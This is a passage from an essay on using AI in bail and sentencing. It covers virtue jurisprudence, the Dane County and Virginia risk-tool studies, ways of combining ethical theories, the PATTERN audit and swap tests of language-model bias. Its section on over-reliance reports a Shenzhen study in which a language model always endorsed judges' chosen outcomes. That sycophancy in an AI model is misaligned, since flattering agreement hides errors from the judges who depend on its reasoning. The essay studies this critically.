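| Temperance | Her own desires don't sway her | Probably little |
| Courage | She will risk her career and reputation for justice | A low score makes release easier to defend, and a high score makes it harder |
| Good temper | Her anger fits the provocation | A model could point out an angry passage in her draft |
| Intelligence | She understands the law and complicated facts | Research tools help, unless she stops reading the sources |
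| Wisdom | She chooses the right ends and means in the particular case | A ready-made answer may fix her view before she has looked closely |

In *Virtue Jurisprudence*, Solum (2003) divides the virtue of justice into impartiality, which is even-handed sympathy for everyone a decision affects, and integrity, which is respect for the law and concern for its coherence. He argues that a theory based on virtue best explains equity and how two judges can lawfully disagree.

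Almost anyone could accept this list, but Solum builds a controversial theory on it. The theory starts from the virtuous judge, whereas many theories start from a definition of a correct decision and derive from it the traits that help a judge reach one. On Solum's theory, a decision is lawful if a virtuous judge would characteristically make it in the circumstances, but it is just only if a virtuous judge actually makes it, acting from her virtues. A machine without virtues could therefore reach the lawful result every time and never make a just decision. The same would be true of a lazy judge who signed excellent drafts without reading them.

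*The Limits of Virtue Jurisprudence* (2003) agrees that judges need virtues but argues that a judge's vice does not necessarily corrupt her decisions, because due process matters too. This seems right. If a bad-tempered judge hears both sides properly and frees a man because there is no evidence against him, the man has received justice. A judge's character matters most where law and procedure leave her a real choice.

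Another common objection is that "do what a virtuous judge would do" is useless to anyone who doesn't already know what that is. Peped's *Is it impossible to apply the virtues?* describes a mocking version of this objection, in which a pregnant teenager has to ask whether Socrates would have had an abortion in her circumstances. The philosopher Rosalind Hursthouse replied that we can draw many rules from the names of virtues and vices, such as "do what is honest" and "do not do what is dishonest".

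Rules such as "Do not be cowardly" help a judge more than their critics allow. Before she jails a burglary defendant, for example, she can ask whether she would do the same if no newspaper could report her mistake. But the rules don't settle a case where kindness to a tenant looks like unfairness to a landlord. A programmer would have to decide what is fair in such a case before encoding "do what is fair."

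### Building virtue into the machine

One response is to have the machine learn virtues from experience, as people do. Stenseke (2022), in *Artificial virtuous agents in a multi-agent tragedy of the commons*, built what he describes as the first technical implementation. His general design has six parts:

1. An input network classifies the situation and works out which virtue it calls for.
2. A network for that virtue chooses an action.
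3. The agent carries out the action.
4. An outcome network classifies what happened.
5. A reward system checks whether the outcome brought the agent closer to its goal, which stands in for Aristotle's *eudaimonia*, or flourishing.
6. A learning system strengthens the virtue that produced the action if the reward rose and weakens it if the reward fell.

Stenseke tested a version of this in a simulated world where agents cross bridges to find food and sometimes fall into the water. They choose whether to rescue one another, share food and tell the truth about where it is. Each agent has a level of courage, generosity and honesty between −1 and +1. As Aristotle thought, the virtue lies between the extremes, as courage does between cowardice and recklessness. In the simplest form, a virtue multiplies an input by a weight and triggers the action if the result reaches a threshold. The agents learned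 to deal with these problems of cooperation.

A court would find it much harder to choose the reward. One of Stenseke's examples is a goal of receiving more praise and less blame. A bail system with that goal might be blamed for each rearrest after a release, while needless detentions would go unnoticed. Like a cowardly judge, the system would learn to detain everyone.

The programmer could fix this by attaching a penalty to needless detention. She would then have to decide how large the penalty should be, which is the problem utilitarians face when they set a threshold. The system would be maximizing a total she had defined, and its "virtues" would be whatever habits raised that total. It would also have to learn by trial and error, and a court could hardly let it practice on real defendants.

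Groff and Symons (2023) argue in *Is AI Capable of Aristotelian Full Moral Virtue?* that no such project can fully succeed. On their reading of Aristotle, practical wisdom is neither following rules nor generalizing from examples, so a machine cannot have it. A defender could answer that individual brain cells follow simple rules too, yet people can be wise. A court doesn't need to settle this dispute, because even if machine virtue is possible, success in a simulated world with three virtues is very weak evidence that a machine could judge well. Stenseke's later thesis, *How to build nice robots* (2025), says that designers should pay careful attention to the human practice in which a machine will operate. In a courtroom, that practice includes a judge who has to answer for her decision.

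### The Dane County trial

The alternative is to leave practical wisdom and mercy to the judge and design the tool so that she keeps exercising them. The software then has much less to do, since it only has to control when advice appears, what appears with it and when to withhold it. Many courts do none of this and just show the judge a recommendation, hoping that she uses it well.

The trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested that approach by showing the PSA in a random half of first hearings from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Court commissioners there don't have to follow it, according to the Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review*. The local framework recommended either cash bail or a "signature bond", which is release without payment. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) examines the 1,891 preliminary cases, about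 40% of the total.

| | Without the PSA | With the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Judge agreed with the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Judge chose a signature bond, PSA recommended cash bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Judge chose cash bail, PSA recommended a signature bond | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| All cases in which the judge chose cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |

Agreement rose by 5.6 percentage points. The changes went in both directions, so the total use of cash bail hardly moved.

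The researchers then asked whether the judge's decisions became more accurate. They counted a decision as correct if the judge gave a signature bond to someone who would stay out of trouble with one, or cash bail to someone who would not. Nobody can observe what people given cash bail would have done with a signature bond. But because the two halves were chosen at random, they should contain about the same share of people who would behave well on a signature bond. If the judge gives signature bonds to two fewer such people per 100 when she sees the PSA, she must be demanding cash needlessly from two more. The researchers could therefore estimate the change in errors without guessing the missing outcomes, and they found no significant improvement.

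Following the recommendation automatically would probably have been worse, because more people would have had to post cash bail unnecessarily, without a significant reduction in mistaken releases. The researchers got a similar result when they gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, a language model that is now well out of date.

How strongly this favors the judge depends on how bad needless cash bail is compared with a mistaken release. For violent arrests, the evidence favors the judge if one needless demand for cash is at least 0.35 times as bad as one mistaken release. For missed hearings, it favors her only if the needless demand is at least 1.63 times as bad. Below those values, the data don't show which is better. The researchers found no value at which automatic use of the PSA was clearly better, partly because the county's framework recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases. A more lenient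 framework would have needlessly demanded cash from fewer people.

The final report on the whole trial, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), reached a similar conclusion. It found that the advice changed some decisions noticeably. Among defendants with a new-arrest score of 5 out of 6, signature bonds fell from 58% to 45%. But crime, missed hearings, days in jail and racial fairness did not change significantly.

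Griffin and colleagues offer two likely explanations but aren't certain of either. The PSA may have been poor at separating high-risk from low-risk people in Dane County, or bail decisions may have changed the behavior of only about 5% of defendants. If the second explanation is right, even a perfectly wise judge could have prevented little crime by choosing more carefully who had to pay bail, and a merciful judge would have caused little additional crime by requiring it of fewer people.

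The trial's design may also have affected the result. Raji and Liu (2025) point out in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* that the early data covered a single judge, who saw the score only in even-numbered cases. A judge who wants to treat everyone consistently might ignore a score she sees in half her cases, but rely on it if she saw it in every case. Still, the finding is not unusual. Dyevre (2026) reviews the research in *Man and Machine* and concludes that AI aids have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. In the Utah trial, the PSA made judges somewhat more lenient.

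### Over-reliance and loss of skill

The Dane County judge still departed from the score's recommendation in about a quarter of the cases where she saw it. Language models may be harder to resist because they give reasons with their answers. *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help*, by Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman, criticizes the ordinary chat window for showing one answer and hiding the others the model could have given. Seeing any single answer can pull a person's judgment toward it. The paper cites a laboratory experiment in which an arbitrary number influenced sentences at least as much as precedent did.

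They also suspect that judges will turn to language models most often in hard cases, where the models are more likely to fail. This is a hypothesis, but people do use advice to break ties, so even a weak tool can affect whether someone is released when the decision is close. PBS Wisconsin reported on a Dane County hearing for a man with three pending misdemeanor cases and a missed court date. The official called it "a close call" and followed the PSA, which favored a signature bond.

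Nielsen and colleagues cite the most direct evidence about judges and language models, a 2024 study by Liu and Li of a court in Shenzhen, China. Judges there chose the outcome and then asked a model to justify it. The model always supported their decision, so they could easily overlook mistakes in its reasoning.

These judges may rely too much on the tool, and they also get less practice at testing a decision by writing out the reasons. The study doesn't measure whether their judgment has declined. A court could check this by turning off the tool in a random share of cases each year and tracking whether the judges' unaided decisions get worse over time. Without such a check, a court may not discover that its judges have lost the skill until the software fails.

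### Letting the judge go first

The software could hide its advice until the judge enters a provisional decision and a one-sentence explanation, so that the advice doesn't anchor her judgment. It would then save her provisional and final decisions. The court could see how often she changed her decision after seeing the advice and, where she released the defendant, how the case turned out.

The experiment on arbitrary numbers supports this design, but the Shenzhen study shows that it isn't enough, because the judges there decided first and then used the model only to confirm their decisions. A busy judge could also type a few meaningless words to unlock the advice.

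### Showing the strongest contrary case

The tool should therefore argue against her provisional view. If she plans to jail the burglary defendant, it could point out that about 70 of every 100 people at his risk level are not rearrested. It could add that two of his four points come from his age, and that another point will disappear in a month, when his missed hearing is more than two years old. If she plans to release him, it should make the best case for detention.

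A court that uses a language model should generate the contrary case in a separate conversation to limit sycophancy. Nielsen and colleagues suggest displaying several answers side by side and highlighting where they overlap, which would show the judge at a glance when the model is unsure. But a well-written argument may persuade the judge to abandon a sound decision. A court should test for this by giving judges closed cases with clear answers and counting how often the contrary case leads them to the wrong answer.

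### Knowing when to withhold advice

Designers usually assume that better advice leads to better decisions, as *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) notes, and they seldom ask whether a particular case needs advice. Ben-Michael and colleagues searched the Dane County data for the best simple rule for when to show the PSA. The rule withheld it in the vast majority of cases, showing it only when the scores for missed hearings and new arrests were both fairly high and the violence flag was on. Compared with never showing the PSA, the rule would have prevented about one error per 100 cases, so the judge would have lost very little without the PSA.

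A tool should also withhold advice when the facts are unusual, but it can detect only what is unusual in the data it receives. It might flag a 70-year-old with no record and six pending charges. If the burglary defendant missed court because his daughter was in the hospital, the software would still treat him as an ordinary case. The judge needs a way to tell the tool that an important fact is missing or misleading, and the tool should then withdraw its recommendation instead of leaving a number on the screen.

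### Mercy without a form to fill in

Some courts make judges explain any departure from a recommendation. If following it takes one click and departing from it takes a page of writing, a tired judge will show less mercy. A court could instead require reasons only when a judge is harsher than the recommendation. This would respect Aristotle's point that experienced people often see more than they can prove. It would also leave room for mercy like that of the Virginia judges who were more lenient with young offenders than a risk score recommended.

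The Dane County results give this idea some support. In about 70% of disagreements, the judge was more lenient than the PSA, and her decisions did not lead to significantly more mistaken releases than the PSA's would have. But she may not be typical. Nielsen and colleagues cite a study by Angelova and colleagues in which only about 10% of judges did better than a tool that predicted reoffending.

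Unexplained mercy can also be unfair. A judge may feel mercy most easily for a defendant who reminds her of her own son, which is why Solum insists that sympathy be even-handed. The court can address some of this unfairness by comparing her lenient decisions across groups of defendants, without making her justify each one.

The exemption suits criminal sentencing better than disputes between private parties. When a judge shortens a sentence, the state gives up part of a punishment it was entitled to impose, whereas letting the cleaner stay gives up something that belongs to the landlord. Aristotle's equitable person takes less than his own due, which doesn't entitle him to give away somebody else's. The judge may still be right to let the cleaner stay, but she owes the landlord an explanation of her reasons.

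## Deciding when the theories disagree, and who decides

Suppose a court convicts a 19-year-old of stealing a $2,400 electric bike and selling it online, a nonviolent felony. He has one earlier theft on his juvenile record and a part-time job in a kitchen. The judge can put him on probation or send him to jail for up to a year. Much of the decision depends on his age, and the three theories disagree about how age should affect the sentence.

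### What his age means

The burglary defendant's youth gives a utilitarian a reason to favor a longer sentence and a deontologist a reason to favor a shorter one. The utilitarian's reason weakens as the sentence gets longer, because many people grow out of crime.

In *Miller v. Alabama* (2012), the US Supreme Court barred mandatory life sentences without parole for juveniles, partly because it considered young people less to blame for their crimes. The Court drew its line at 18, so this defendant is just too old to benefit, even though people mature gradually.

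A virtue ethicist would want to know about the 19-year-old's character. *Algorithmic Risk Assessments and the Double-Edged Sword of Youth* (Stevenson and Slobogin, 2018) describes two hypothetical young offenders. One is so impulsive that he is likely to offend again, but he can reason well enough that a judge sees no case for leniency. The other got into trouble because he wanted to please his friends, and a judge might decide that community supervision would address that. Both are risky because they are young, but a wise judge could treat them very differently.

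Stevenson and Slobogin add that youth can never increase a person's blame, because everyone goes through it and nobody chooses it. A judge who reads "high risk" may forget this and picture a bad character when most of the points came from the defendant's age. They compare this with *Huckaby v. Florida*, in which a trial judge accepted that a murderer's mental illness reduced his blame, but still sentenced him to death partly because the killing was so cruel. The state supreme court reversed the sentence because the illness had caused the cruelty.

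### Virginia's experience

The best evidence on how judges handle this conflict comes from Virginia, which *Judging Risk* describes as the first state to build risk assessment into its sentencing guidelines. In July 2002 the state began scoring people convicted of drug, larceny and fraud felonies if the guidelines recommended jail or prison and they had no violent conviction. The score estimated how likely they were to be convicted of another felony within three years of returning to the community. Anyone who scored below a cutoff was recommended for a lighter alternative, such as probation, but the judge could ignore the recommendation. Being under 30 added 13 points to the score, more than the nine added for having been to jail or prison five or more times as an adult.

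*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) measured the tool's effect on sentencing. People just below the cutoff are nearly identical to people just above it, so a jump in sentences at that point should come from the recommendation. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The paper also compared eligible defendants with ineligible ones before and after 2002 to find the tool's net effect.

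The tool was meant only to lower sentences, but judges seem to have treated a missing recommendation as a warning. Sentences fell by about 7% for the fifth of defendants with the lowest predicted scores and rose by about 10% for the fifth with the highest. A separate tool for sex offenders could only raise the recommended maximum, yet sentences for rape fell by about 24%. Several judges told the researchers that a low score protects a lenient judge from public anger, which may explain the drop.

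The published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024), concludes that the tool for nonviolent offenders brought no detectable gain in public safety and no detectable fall in incarceration. The lack of a detectable safety gain is puzzling, because giving shorter sentences to low-risk people and longer ones to high-risk people should have reduced crime.

One reason is that judges were lenient to the young. Stevenson and Doleac's *Online Appendix* (2023) shows that defendants under 23 got sentences about 23% shorter than older defendants with the same score, the same recommended sentence and the same judge. The gap hardly changed when the researchers added a second risk estimate of their own. The judges were therefore more likely giving weight to blame or mercy, which the tool didn't count, than responding to signs that some young defendants were safer than their scores implied.

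The tool also predicted poorly. If you picked one person who reoffended and one who didn't, the tool would give the reoffender the higher score about 58% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. A machine-learning model with more information reached only 59%. Prediction is difficult partly because the tool leaves out anyone with a violent record, so the people it compares are already quite similar.

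The working paper tested a third explanation, that jail made people more likely to offend later, and found no support for it. People just above the cutoff, who got more jail time, were 8 percentage points less likely to face a new felony charge within three years and 6 percentage points less likely within seven. For defendants under 23, the estimates were similar in size but too uncertain to rely on. The bail research, however, found that detention raised later crime, so a utilitarian can't assume that jail has the same effect at every stage.

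The leniency did not fully protect young people. After the tool was introduced, defendants under 23 became 4 percentage points more likely to be locked up, relative to older ones. The appendix also estimates what would have happened if judges had always followed the tool, using four definitions of "following". These differ, for example, in whether a low-risk person due for prison gets a year in jail or no time at all.

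| Effect of strict adherence on the chance of incarceration | Range across the four versions |
|---|---|
| All eligible defendants | 19 points lower to 5 points higher |
| Under-23s, relative to older defendants | 8 to 16 points higher |
| Black defendants, relative to others | 2 points lower to 3 points higher |

Strict adherence would probably have reduced incarceration, which fell in three of the four versions, but young people would have fared worse relative to everyone else in all four. The effect by race varied too much to support a conclusion. A utilitarian could reasonably welcome the overall result, but a deontologist would object that young people would be penalized for their youth, which makes them less to blame.

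### Four ways to settle the conflict

Designers can combine the theories in at least four ways. To compare these methods, suppose we use invented numbers to score four possible sentences for the 19-year-old under each theory.

| Sentence | Utilitarian | Deontologist | Virtue ethicist | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probation | 0 | 3 | 8 | 11 |
| Probation with a nightly curfew | 3 | 5 | 6 | 14 |
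| Three months in jail | 4 | 6 | 3 | 13 |
| Twelve months in jail | 16 | 0 | 0 | 16 |

This utilitarian thinks each month in jail prevents more harm than it does. The deontologist thinks he deserves about three months. The virtue ethicist thinks he can still change and that jail would teach him worse habits. The four methods lead to four different sentences:

| Method | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Limit the sentence by what he deserves, then maximize welfare | Three months in jail |
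| Add up the scores | Twelve months in jail |
| Let the theories bargain and vote | Probation with a curfew |
| Return the conflict to the judge | Probation, if she learns that he was following an older friend |

One method is to apply limits first. Suppose the law says that nobody the defendant's age can deserve more than six months for this crime. That side constraint rules out twelve months, and the program picks the remaining sentence that does the most good, which is three months. This method is easy to explain to a defendant.

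Its main weakness is that almost everything depends on where the limit is set. If the limit were a year, he would serve a year. Below the limit, his age still counts against him, because the program can add months for risk until the sentence reaches six months. A stricter version would let risk shorten a sentence but never lengthen it. The 2017 revision of the Model Penal Code, a set of model criminal laws for American states, leans toward this version. According to *Assessing Risk* (2019), it urges courts to use risk to find people who could get lighter sentences. Virginia's tool formally followed that rule, but high-risk defendants still got longer sentences.

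If the program uses a weighted sum of the theories' scores, with equal weights, twelve months wins with 16 points, although two of the three theories rank it last. It wins because the utilitarian used bigger numbers. If we halve all the utilitarian's scores, twelve months drops to 8 and the curfew wins with 12.5, even though nothing about the defendant or the crime has changed.

Nobody knows the right scale, because the theories' scores measure different things. When a court weighs wrongful detention against wrongful release, it can treat both as harms and ask people how bad each one is. But the deontologist's 6 is not an amount of harm, and no survey can show how many undeserved days in jail equal one prevented theft. A designer could stretch every theory's scores to run from 0 to 10, and the curfew would win again, but this assumes that the stakes are equally high under every theory in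 every case. A deontologist may think that a choice between jail and freedom matters far more than a choice between two curfews.

A designer can avoid comparing scales by following whichever theory seems most likely to be right. Someone who gave utilitarianism a 40% chance and the other two theories 30% each would choose twelve months, while believing that utilitarianism was probably wrong.

In a moral parliament, an approach the philosopher Toby Ord has defended, imaginary delegates for each theory debate, bargain and vote. They act as if a lottery would choose the winner, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes, so even a small minority has something to bargain with.

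Each theory gets one delegate. If all three delegates vote for their favorites, the three sentences tie with one vote each. The deontologist and the virtue ethicist can do better by agreeing on the curfew. The deontologist scores the curfew 5 and an even chance of probation or three months 4.5. The virtue ethicist scores them 6 and 5.5. The curfew therefore wins by two votes to one, without anyone having to compare one theory's scores with another's.

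The result depends on how the designer allocates seats. If utilitarianism had three delegates, one each for deterrence, incapacitation and rehabilitation, they could outvote the other two. The compromise is also hard to justify to the defendant, because it is not the best sentence under any of the theories, and the court could tell him only that the delegates agreed on it.

Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler propose automating the parliament with language models for the same three theories. Each model writes an answer, the others revise it, and all of them score the results from 0 to 1. The system then picks the answer with the highest weighted total, which brings back the problem of comparing scales. The researchers tested only the scoring. When the models were given 40 examples, their scores for 20 other answers had an error 57.3% lower than a simpler method's. But the simpler method was given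 no examples, so the examples may explain much of the improvement. Matching people's scores also doesn't show that a court's sentence is right.

The program could leave the decision to the judge by showing her that the theories disagree and suggesting a question that might help, such as whether the defendant planned the theft or went along with someone else. If she learns that an older friend talked him into it, she may find him less to blame and choose probation, but she might choose jail if he had been stealing bikes every week.

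Judicial discretion keeps the decision with somebody who can hear the defendant and give reasons, but it also leads to inconsistency. In a survey that Stevenson and Doleac's working paper cites, about half of Virginia's judges always or almost always considered the risk score, while 38% relied mainly on experience. One judge said, "I also don't go to psychics." Discretion can also let in bias. Black defendants got sentences about 12% longer than other defendants with the same score, recommended sentence and judge. The discretion that helped young defendants therefore seems to have hurt Black defendants, although unrecorded differences between cases may explain part of the gap.

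The best arrangement for criminal sentencing is probably for the law to set a maximum sentence based on blame, and for a judge who can see where the theories conflict to decide within it. A weighted sum is still useful for testing how fragile a recommendation is. If a small change in the weights changes the sentence, the judge should know.

### Who chose in Virginia

Someone has to set the limit, the weights or the seats. Virginia's documents show how this authority can end up spread across several bodies.

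| Choice | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Explore diverting the lowest-risk 25% of drug and property offenders bound for jail or prison | Legislature |
| Predict a new felony conviction within three years | Sentencing commission |
| Add 13 points for being under 30 | Sentencing commission |
| Skip the score in some plea deals | Prosecutors and others who fill in the forms |
| Follow the recommendation or not | Judge |

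According to the Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission's *2025 Annual Report* (2025), the legislature's 1994 request concerned risk and did not mention age. The 13 points came from the commission's statistical study of 1,500 offenders. They were a reasonable answer to the question of who reoffends, but they also determined how much youth would count against a person, which is an ethical question.

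Virginia later replaced the tool with two newer ones, so the points may have changed. In the year to June 2025, officials scored 4,225 people and recommended alternatives for 49% of them, almost twice the original 25%. Judges gave some kind of alternative to about half of those people.

The rules around the tool also favor some choices over others. If the 19-year-old scores below the cutoff, both jail and an alternative comply with the guidelines. If he scores above it and the judge wants to give him probation, she normally has to explain the departure in writing. Since 2009, legislators have formally considered judges' compliance with the guidelines at reappointment. Under a 2021 change, if the recommended range starts at three years or less and the judge finds that he accepted responsibility or showed remorse, the lower end falls to zero. This lets her consider his character without departing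 from the guidelines. Judges used this rule or its equivalent for longer sentences in 17.8% of cases.

### Who should choose

A legislature has the best claim to rank the aims of punishment, because voters can remove its members and anyone can read its statutes. Not every state has left the choice to legislators. Stevenson and Doleac's appendix lists 27 states that use some form of risk assessment at sentencing. Pennsylvania has a statute on it, whereas in Iowa the state supreme court allowed judges to consider scores although no statute required them to. But legislatures can rush through a harsh rule after one shocking crime, and a deontologist would deny that a majority may vote away a defendant's rights. Constitutional courts therefore need the power to overrule legislatures.

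A sentencing commission is better at working out what a rule will do. Virginia's includes six judges or justices, and the Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 64* (2025) raised its total membership from 17 to 18. A commission can estimate how many more young people would go to jail if age added 13 points instead of five. It should publish that estimate and ask the legislature to approve the weight given to age, instead of treating it as a technical detail.

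A vendor has the weakest claim to decide. The company behind COMPAS has not disclosed how much age counts in its violence score, so Stevenson and Slobogin inferred it from 4,020 Florida cases. Age alone explained 57% of the variation in scores, while the available criminal history measures explained about 20%. Some of age's apparent effect may come from related facts missing from their data, such as employment. A company could have good statistical reasons for this weighting, but no voter or judge approved it, and a court that buys the score adopts the weighting without knowing what it is. The contract should at least require the vendor to disclose the weights and let the court change them.

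Whoever chooses which system to buy can therefore influence the values it applies. Judge I Opperman of the Johannesburg High Court addressed this in a concurring judgment in *FJL v TGO*, a 2026 case that was apparently among South Africa's first on AI in judging. According to *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Judicial decision-making* (2026), she drew on international research to argue that the judiciary should keep control over how AI systems are developed, bought and used, so that human oversight and independent reasoning remain central.

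Her argument is especially strong in criminal cases, where the state is one of the parties. If the ministry that employs the prosecutors also chose the risk score, it could favor detention by choosing a particular target or threshold, without speaking to a judge. But judges who choose a system may be reluctant to find it unlawful when a defendant challenges it, and they are usually less accountable to voters than legislators are. They should be able to use control over procurement to reject a tool that interferes with their reasoning, but not to decide on their own that preventing crime matters more than blame.

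A panel of randomly chosen residents could help with questions that experts have no special authority to answer. Its members could hear from victims, former prisoners and statisticians before recommending how to treat young offenders. Their advice should not bind the legislature, because they would not have to live with the results as a defendant would, and voters could not remove them. But they could ask the legislature whether a 19-year-old should ever spend longer in jail than a 40-year-old for stealing the same bike, a question that is easy to miss in a table of points.

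## Auditing whether the system follows its stated values

An audit checks whether a system does what the people who chose its values intended. For example, a legislature can decide that a 19-year-old should never serve longer than a 40-year-old for stealing the same bike, but the court's software can still recommend a longer sentence for the 19-year-old.

### Turning a value into a test

To audit a system against its stated values, the court has to restate each value as a claim that evidence could disprove, usually one that includes a number. An auditor can't test "be fair" because no result would contradict it.

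| Stated value | Testable claim | Test |
|---|---|---|
| A score means the same for everyone | Among people given a 30% risk, 27–33% of each racial group have a new arrest | Compare scores with later records |
| Wealth doesn't count against anyone (deontology) | Making a rich defendant poor changes the advice no more often than running the same file twice does | Swap test |
| The system does more good than harm (utilitarianism) | Judges who see the score order fewer days in jail, with no more new arrests | Randomized trial |
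| Judges keep using their own judgment (virtue ethics) | Judges catch at least nine in ten serious errors planted in drafts | Planted errors in closed cases |

The audit then has six steps:

1. Write down the claims, and what would count as failing them, before looking at any results. Otherwise a court that finds a gap of six points can decide that it would have tolerated seven.
2. Choose the data. The best test cases are recent ones from the same court that the designers did not use to build the system.
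3. Test the model alone.
4. Test the judge using it, as the Dane County trial did, because she may ignore good advice or follow bad advice.
5. Publish the results, with enough raw counts for outsiders to redo the arithmetic.
6. Repeat the audit after every change to the model, the prompt or the threshold, and also when the law or policing changes.

### Calibration and errors by group

To check a risk score's calibration, an auditor sorts people into score bands, counts how many in each band were arrested again, and repeats the count for each group. To check its errors, the auditor calculates the false positive and false negative rates for each group. As the COMPAS dispute showed, a gap between groups doesn't by itself prove that the score is faulty.

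Small groups make both checks unreliable. If 300 people from one group have a 30% score, their rearrest rate could easily fall anywhere from 25% to 35% by chance, so the auditor couldn't confirm the 27–33% claim in the table.

### The audit of PATTERN

The US Bureau of Prisons scores federal prisoners with a tool called PATTERN. Judges don't use it, but it affects how soon prisoners are released. Eligible prisoners earn 10 days of credit toward early release for every 30 days of approved programs, and those rated minimum or low risk can earn 15. The First Step Act of 2018 requires the Justice Department to review every year whether the tool is accurate, whether prisoners can lower their scores, and whether it is racially and ethnically neutral.

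The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) covers 40,293 people who left federal prison in the year to September 2019. It counts a new arrest or a return to federal custody within three years as reoffending. The tool, called PATTERN, has separate scales for men and women, and for any reoffending and violent reoffending.

The tool predicted fairly well. On the general scale, men who reoffended scored higher than men who didn't about 78% of the time, compared with 58% for Virginia's sentencing tool, whose prediction task was harder.

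Prisoners could also lower their scores. Between their first and last assessments, 30.5% of men moved to a lower risk level on the general scale, and their average score fell by 7.5 points, though 2.4 of those points came from getting older. On the men's violence scale, age accounted for nearly half of the fall. People whose risk level fell reoffended least, but this doesn't show that the programs helped them, since people who finish programs may already be more determined to stay out of trouble.

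The results on race were worse. The review includes its raw counts, so we can calculate how many men at each level of the general scale reoffended.

| Risk level | White | Black | Hispanic | Native American |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 12% | 7% | 7% | 12% |
| Low | 32% | 30% | 31% | 56% |
| Medium | 63% | 55% | 58% | 78% |
| High | 80% | 76% | 76% | 87% |

A Native American man rated low risk was about as likely to reoffend as a Black man rated medium risk, but only the man rated low risk can earn the extra credit. The top right figure covers just 34 men. Among men with the same score, Black men were 6.6 percentage points less likely to reoffend than white men, and Native American men were 12.5 points more likely. On the violence scale, however, Black men were 4.9 points more likely than white men with the same score to be arrested for a violent offense. Lowering Black men's scores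 on both scales would therefore reduce the error on the first but increase it on the violence scale.

The error rates differed too. Among men who did not reoffend, PATTERN's general scale had put 41% of Black men but only 19% of white men in the medium or high risk levels. By Chouldechova's equation, different rates of reoffending explain about 10 points of this 22-point gap, compared with about 18 of 22 points in the COMPAS data.

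### What the government did about it

Audits had already led to repairs. The first yearly review, in January 2021, found mistakes in how the tool's items were coded and scored, and the department rebuilt it. The attorney general later moved the cutoffs between risk levels, which reduced the racial impact.

The overprediction for Black prisoners has lasted longer. It was present in the original version, and by the latest review it had grown for both men and women. The National Institute of Justice calls these disparities its leading concern. It added a statistician to the review team, and the Bureau of Prisons began working with the University of California, Berkeley, to measure reconviction instead of rearrest. In August 2024 nobody knew when those data would be ready, and the review announced no new change to the scoring. The First Step Act requires disparities to be "reduced to the greatest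 extent possible", but it doesn't set a level of disparity that would force a change. The department could arguably report the same disparities every year and still comply. A court can avoid this by deciding in advance how large a disparity would require it to suspend the system.

The audit also used scores that the researchers calculated afterwards from old records, because the people it studied had left prison before PATTERN came into use in January 2020. In practice, the Bureau scores some people differently. It gives prisoners on a waiting list for high school equivalency classes the credit for being enrolled, but the validated version does not.

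The audit was also not fully independent. Labrecque, Hester and Gwinn (2025) describe *Revalidation of the first step act risk assessment* as the first external validation of PATTERN, but Labrecque and Hester are also the consultants the government hired for its own reviews. Their findings may be sound, and the official review openly reports unfavorable results. Still, a court should have someone with no stake in the tool repeat the main calculations, which is easy to do from the published counts.

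### How a swap test works

An auditor can use a swap test to check a language model's sentencing decisions, which can't be checked against later events. The auditor takes a case file, changes one legally irrelevant fact, such as whether the defendant is rich or poor, and runs both versions in separate conversations. The sentence should be the same both times, so the auditor doesn't need to know the correct one.

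When an auditor swaps a fact in a case file to see whether the model's answer changes, the auditor has to change every detail that reflects that fact. If the defendant is now poor, for example, the file should not still list a yacht. The auditor should also run each unchanged file twice. If the model's answers differ between those two runs in 8% of files, a 10% difference after a swap is mostly noise.

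The test needs far more files than people tend to expect. Suppose a model recommends jail about half the time, and a court wants to detect a gap of five percentage points between rich and poor defendants. It will accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of finding a real gap. If it uses different files for the two groups, the number it needs in each is:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² ≈ 1,570

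The figures 1.96 and 0.84 are the standard values for that risk and that chance. Detecting a gap half as large would take four times as many files.

Using the same files for both groups reduces the number needed, because differences between cases cancel out. Suppose the swap changes the recommendation in 15% of files, and the model treats the poor version more harshly in 10% and the rich version more harshly in 5%. The gap is still five points, but about 470 files are now enough, each run in both versions. These need to be different cases, because running one file 470 times would show only how the model handles that case.

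### Bias in sentencing

*LLMs on Trial* (Hu, Xue and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest swap test of judicial AI. The researchers made 177,100 versions of 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments by varying 65 facts that should not affect the sentence, from the defendant's sex and wealth to the judge's age and whether the court broadcast the trial online. They did not vary a fact where it could matter legally, such as the defendant's occupation in a bribery case.

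The researchers made 96 comparisons for each model, so at a 5% significance threshold about five would suggest bias by chance even if the model had none. They therefore tested whether each model had more significant results than chance would explain. Of 15 models set to be as predictable as possible, 14 had more. On average, changing an irrelevant fact changed the sentence in more than 15% of judgments.

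The biases often matched those that earlier research had found in courts. Where the defendant's sex affected the sentence, models were generally more lenient to women, and where household registration did, they tended to be harsher on people registered in rural areas. Models whose sentences were closer to the real ones were more biased, which suggests that they had learned the judges' prejudices along with their sentencing habits. On average, though, the models' sentences differed from the real ones by more than five years.

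A model can also look fair because it is inconsistent. Hu and colleagues found fewer significant biases in the less consistent models, probably because random variation hid them. A court that checked only for bias might therefore choose a model whose sentences depend more on chance.

Some of the results may be fair. The level of the court was one of the facts that most often affected sentences, but higher courts usually hear more serious cases, so court level might be a reasonable sign of how serious the crime was. The effect of wealth, which was significant in 10 of 13 models, is more clearly unfair. The study mostly used small and medium-sized models without extended reasoning, and stronger ones have since come out. In its sample, newer models were no less biased than older ones.

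### Victims, prestige and the order of evidence

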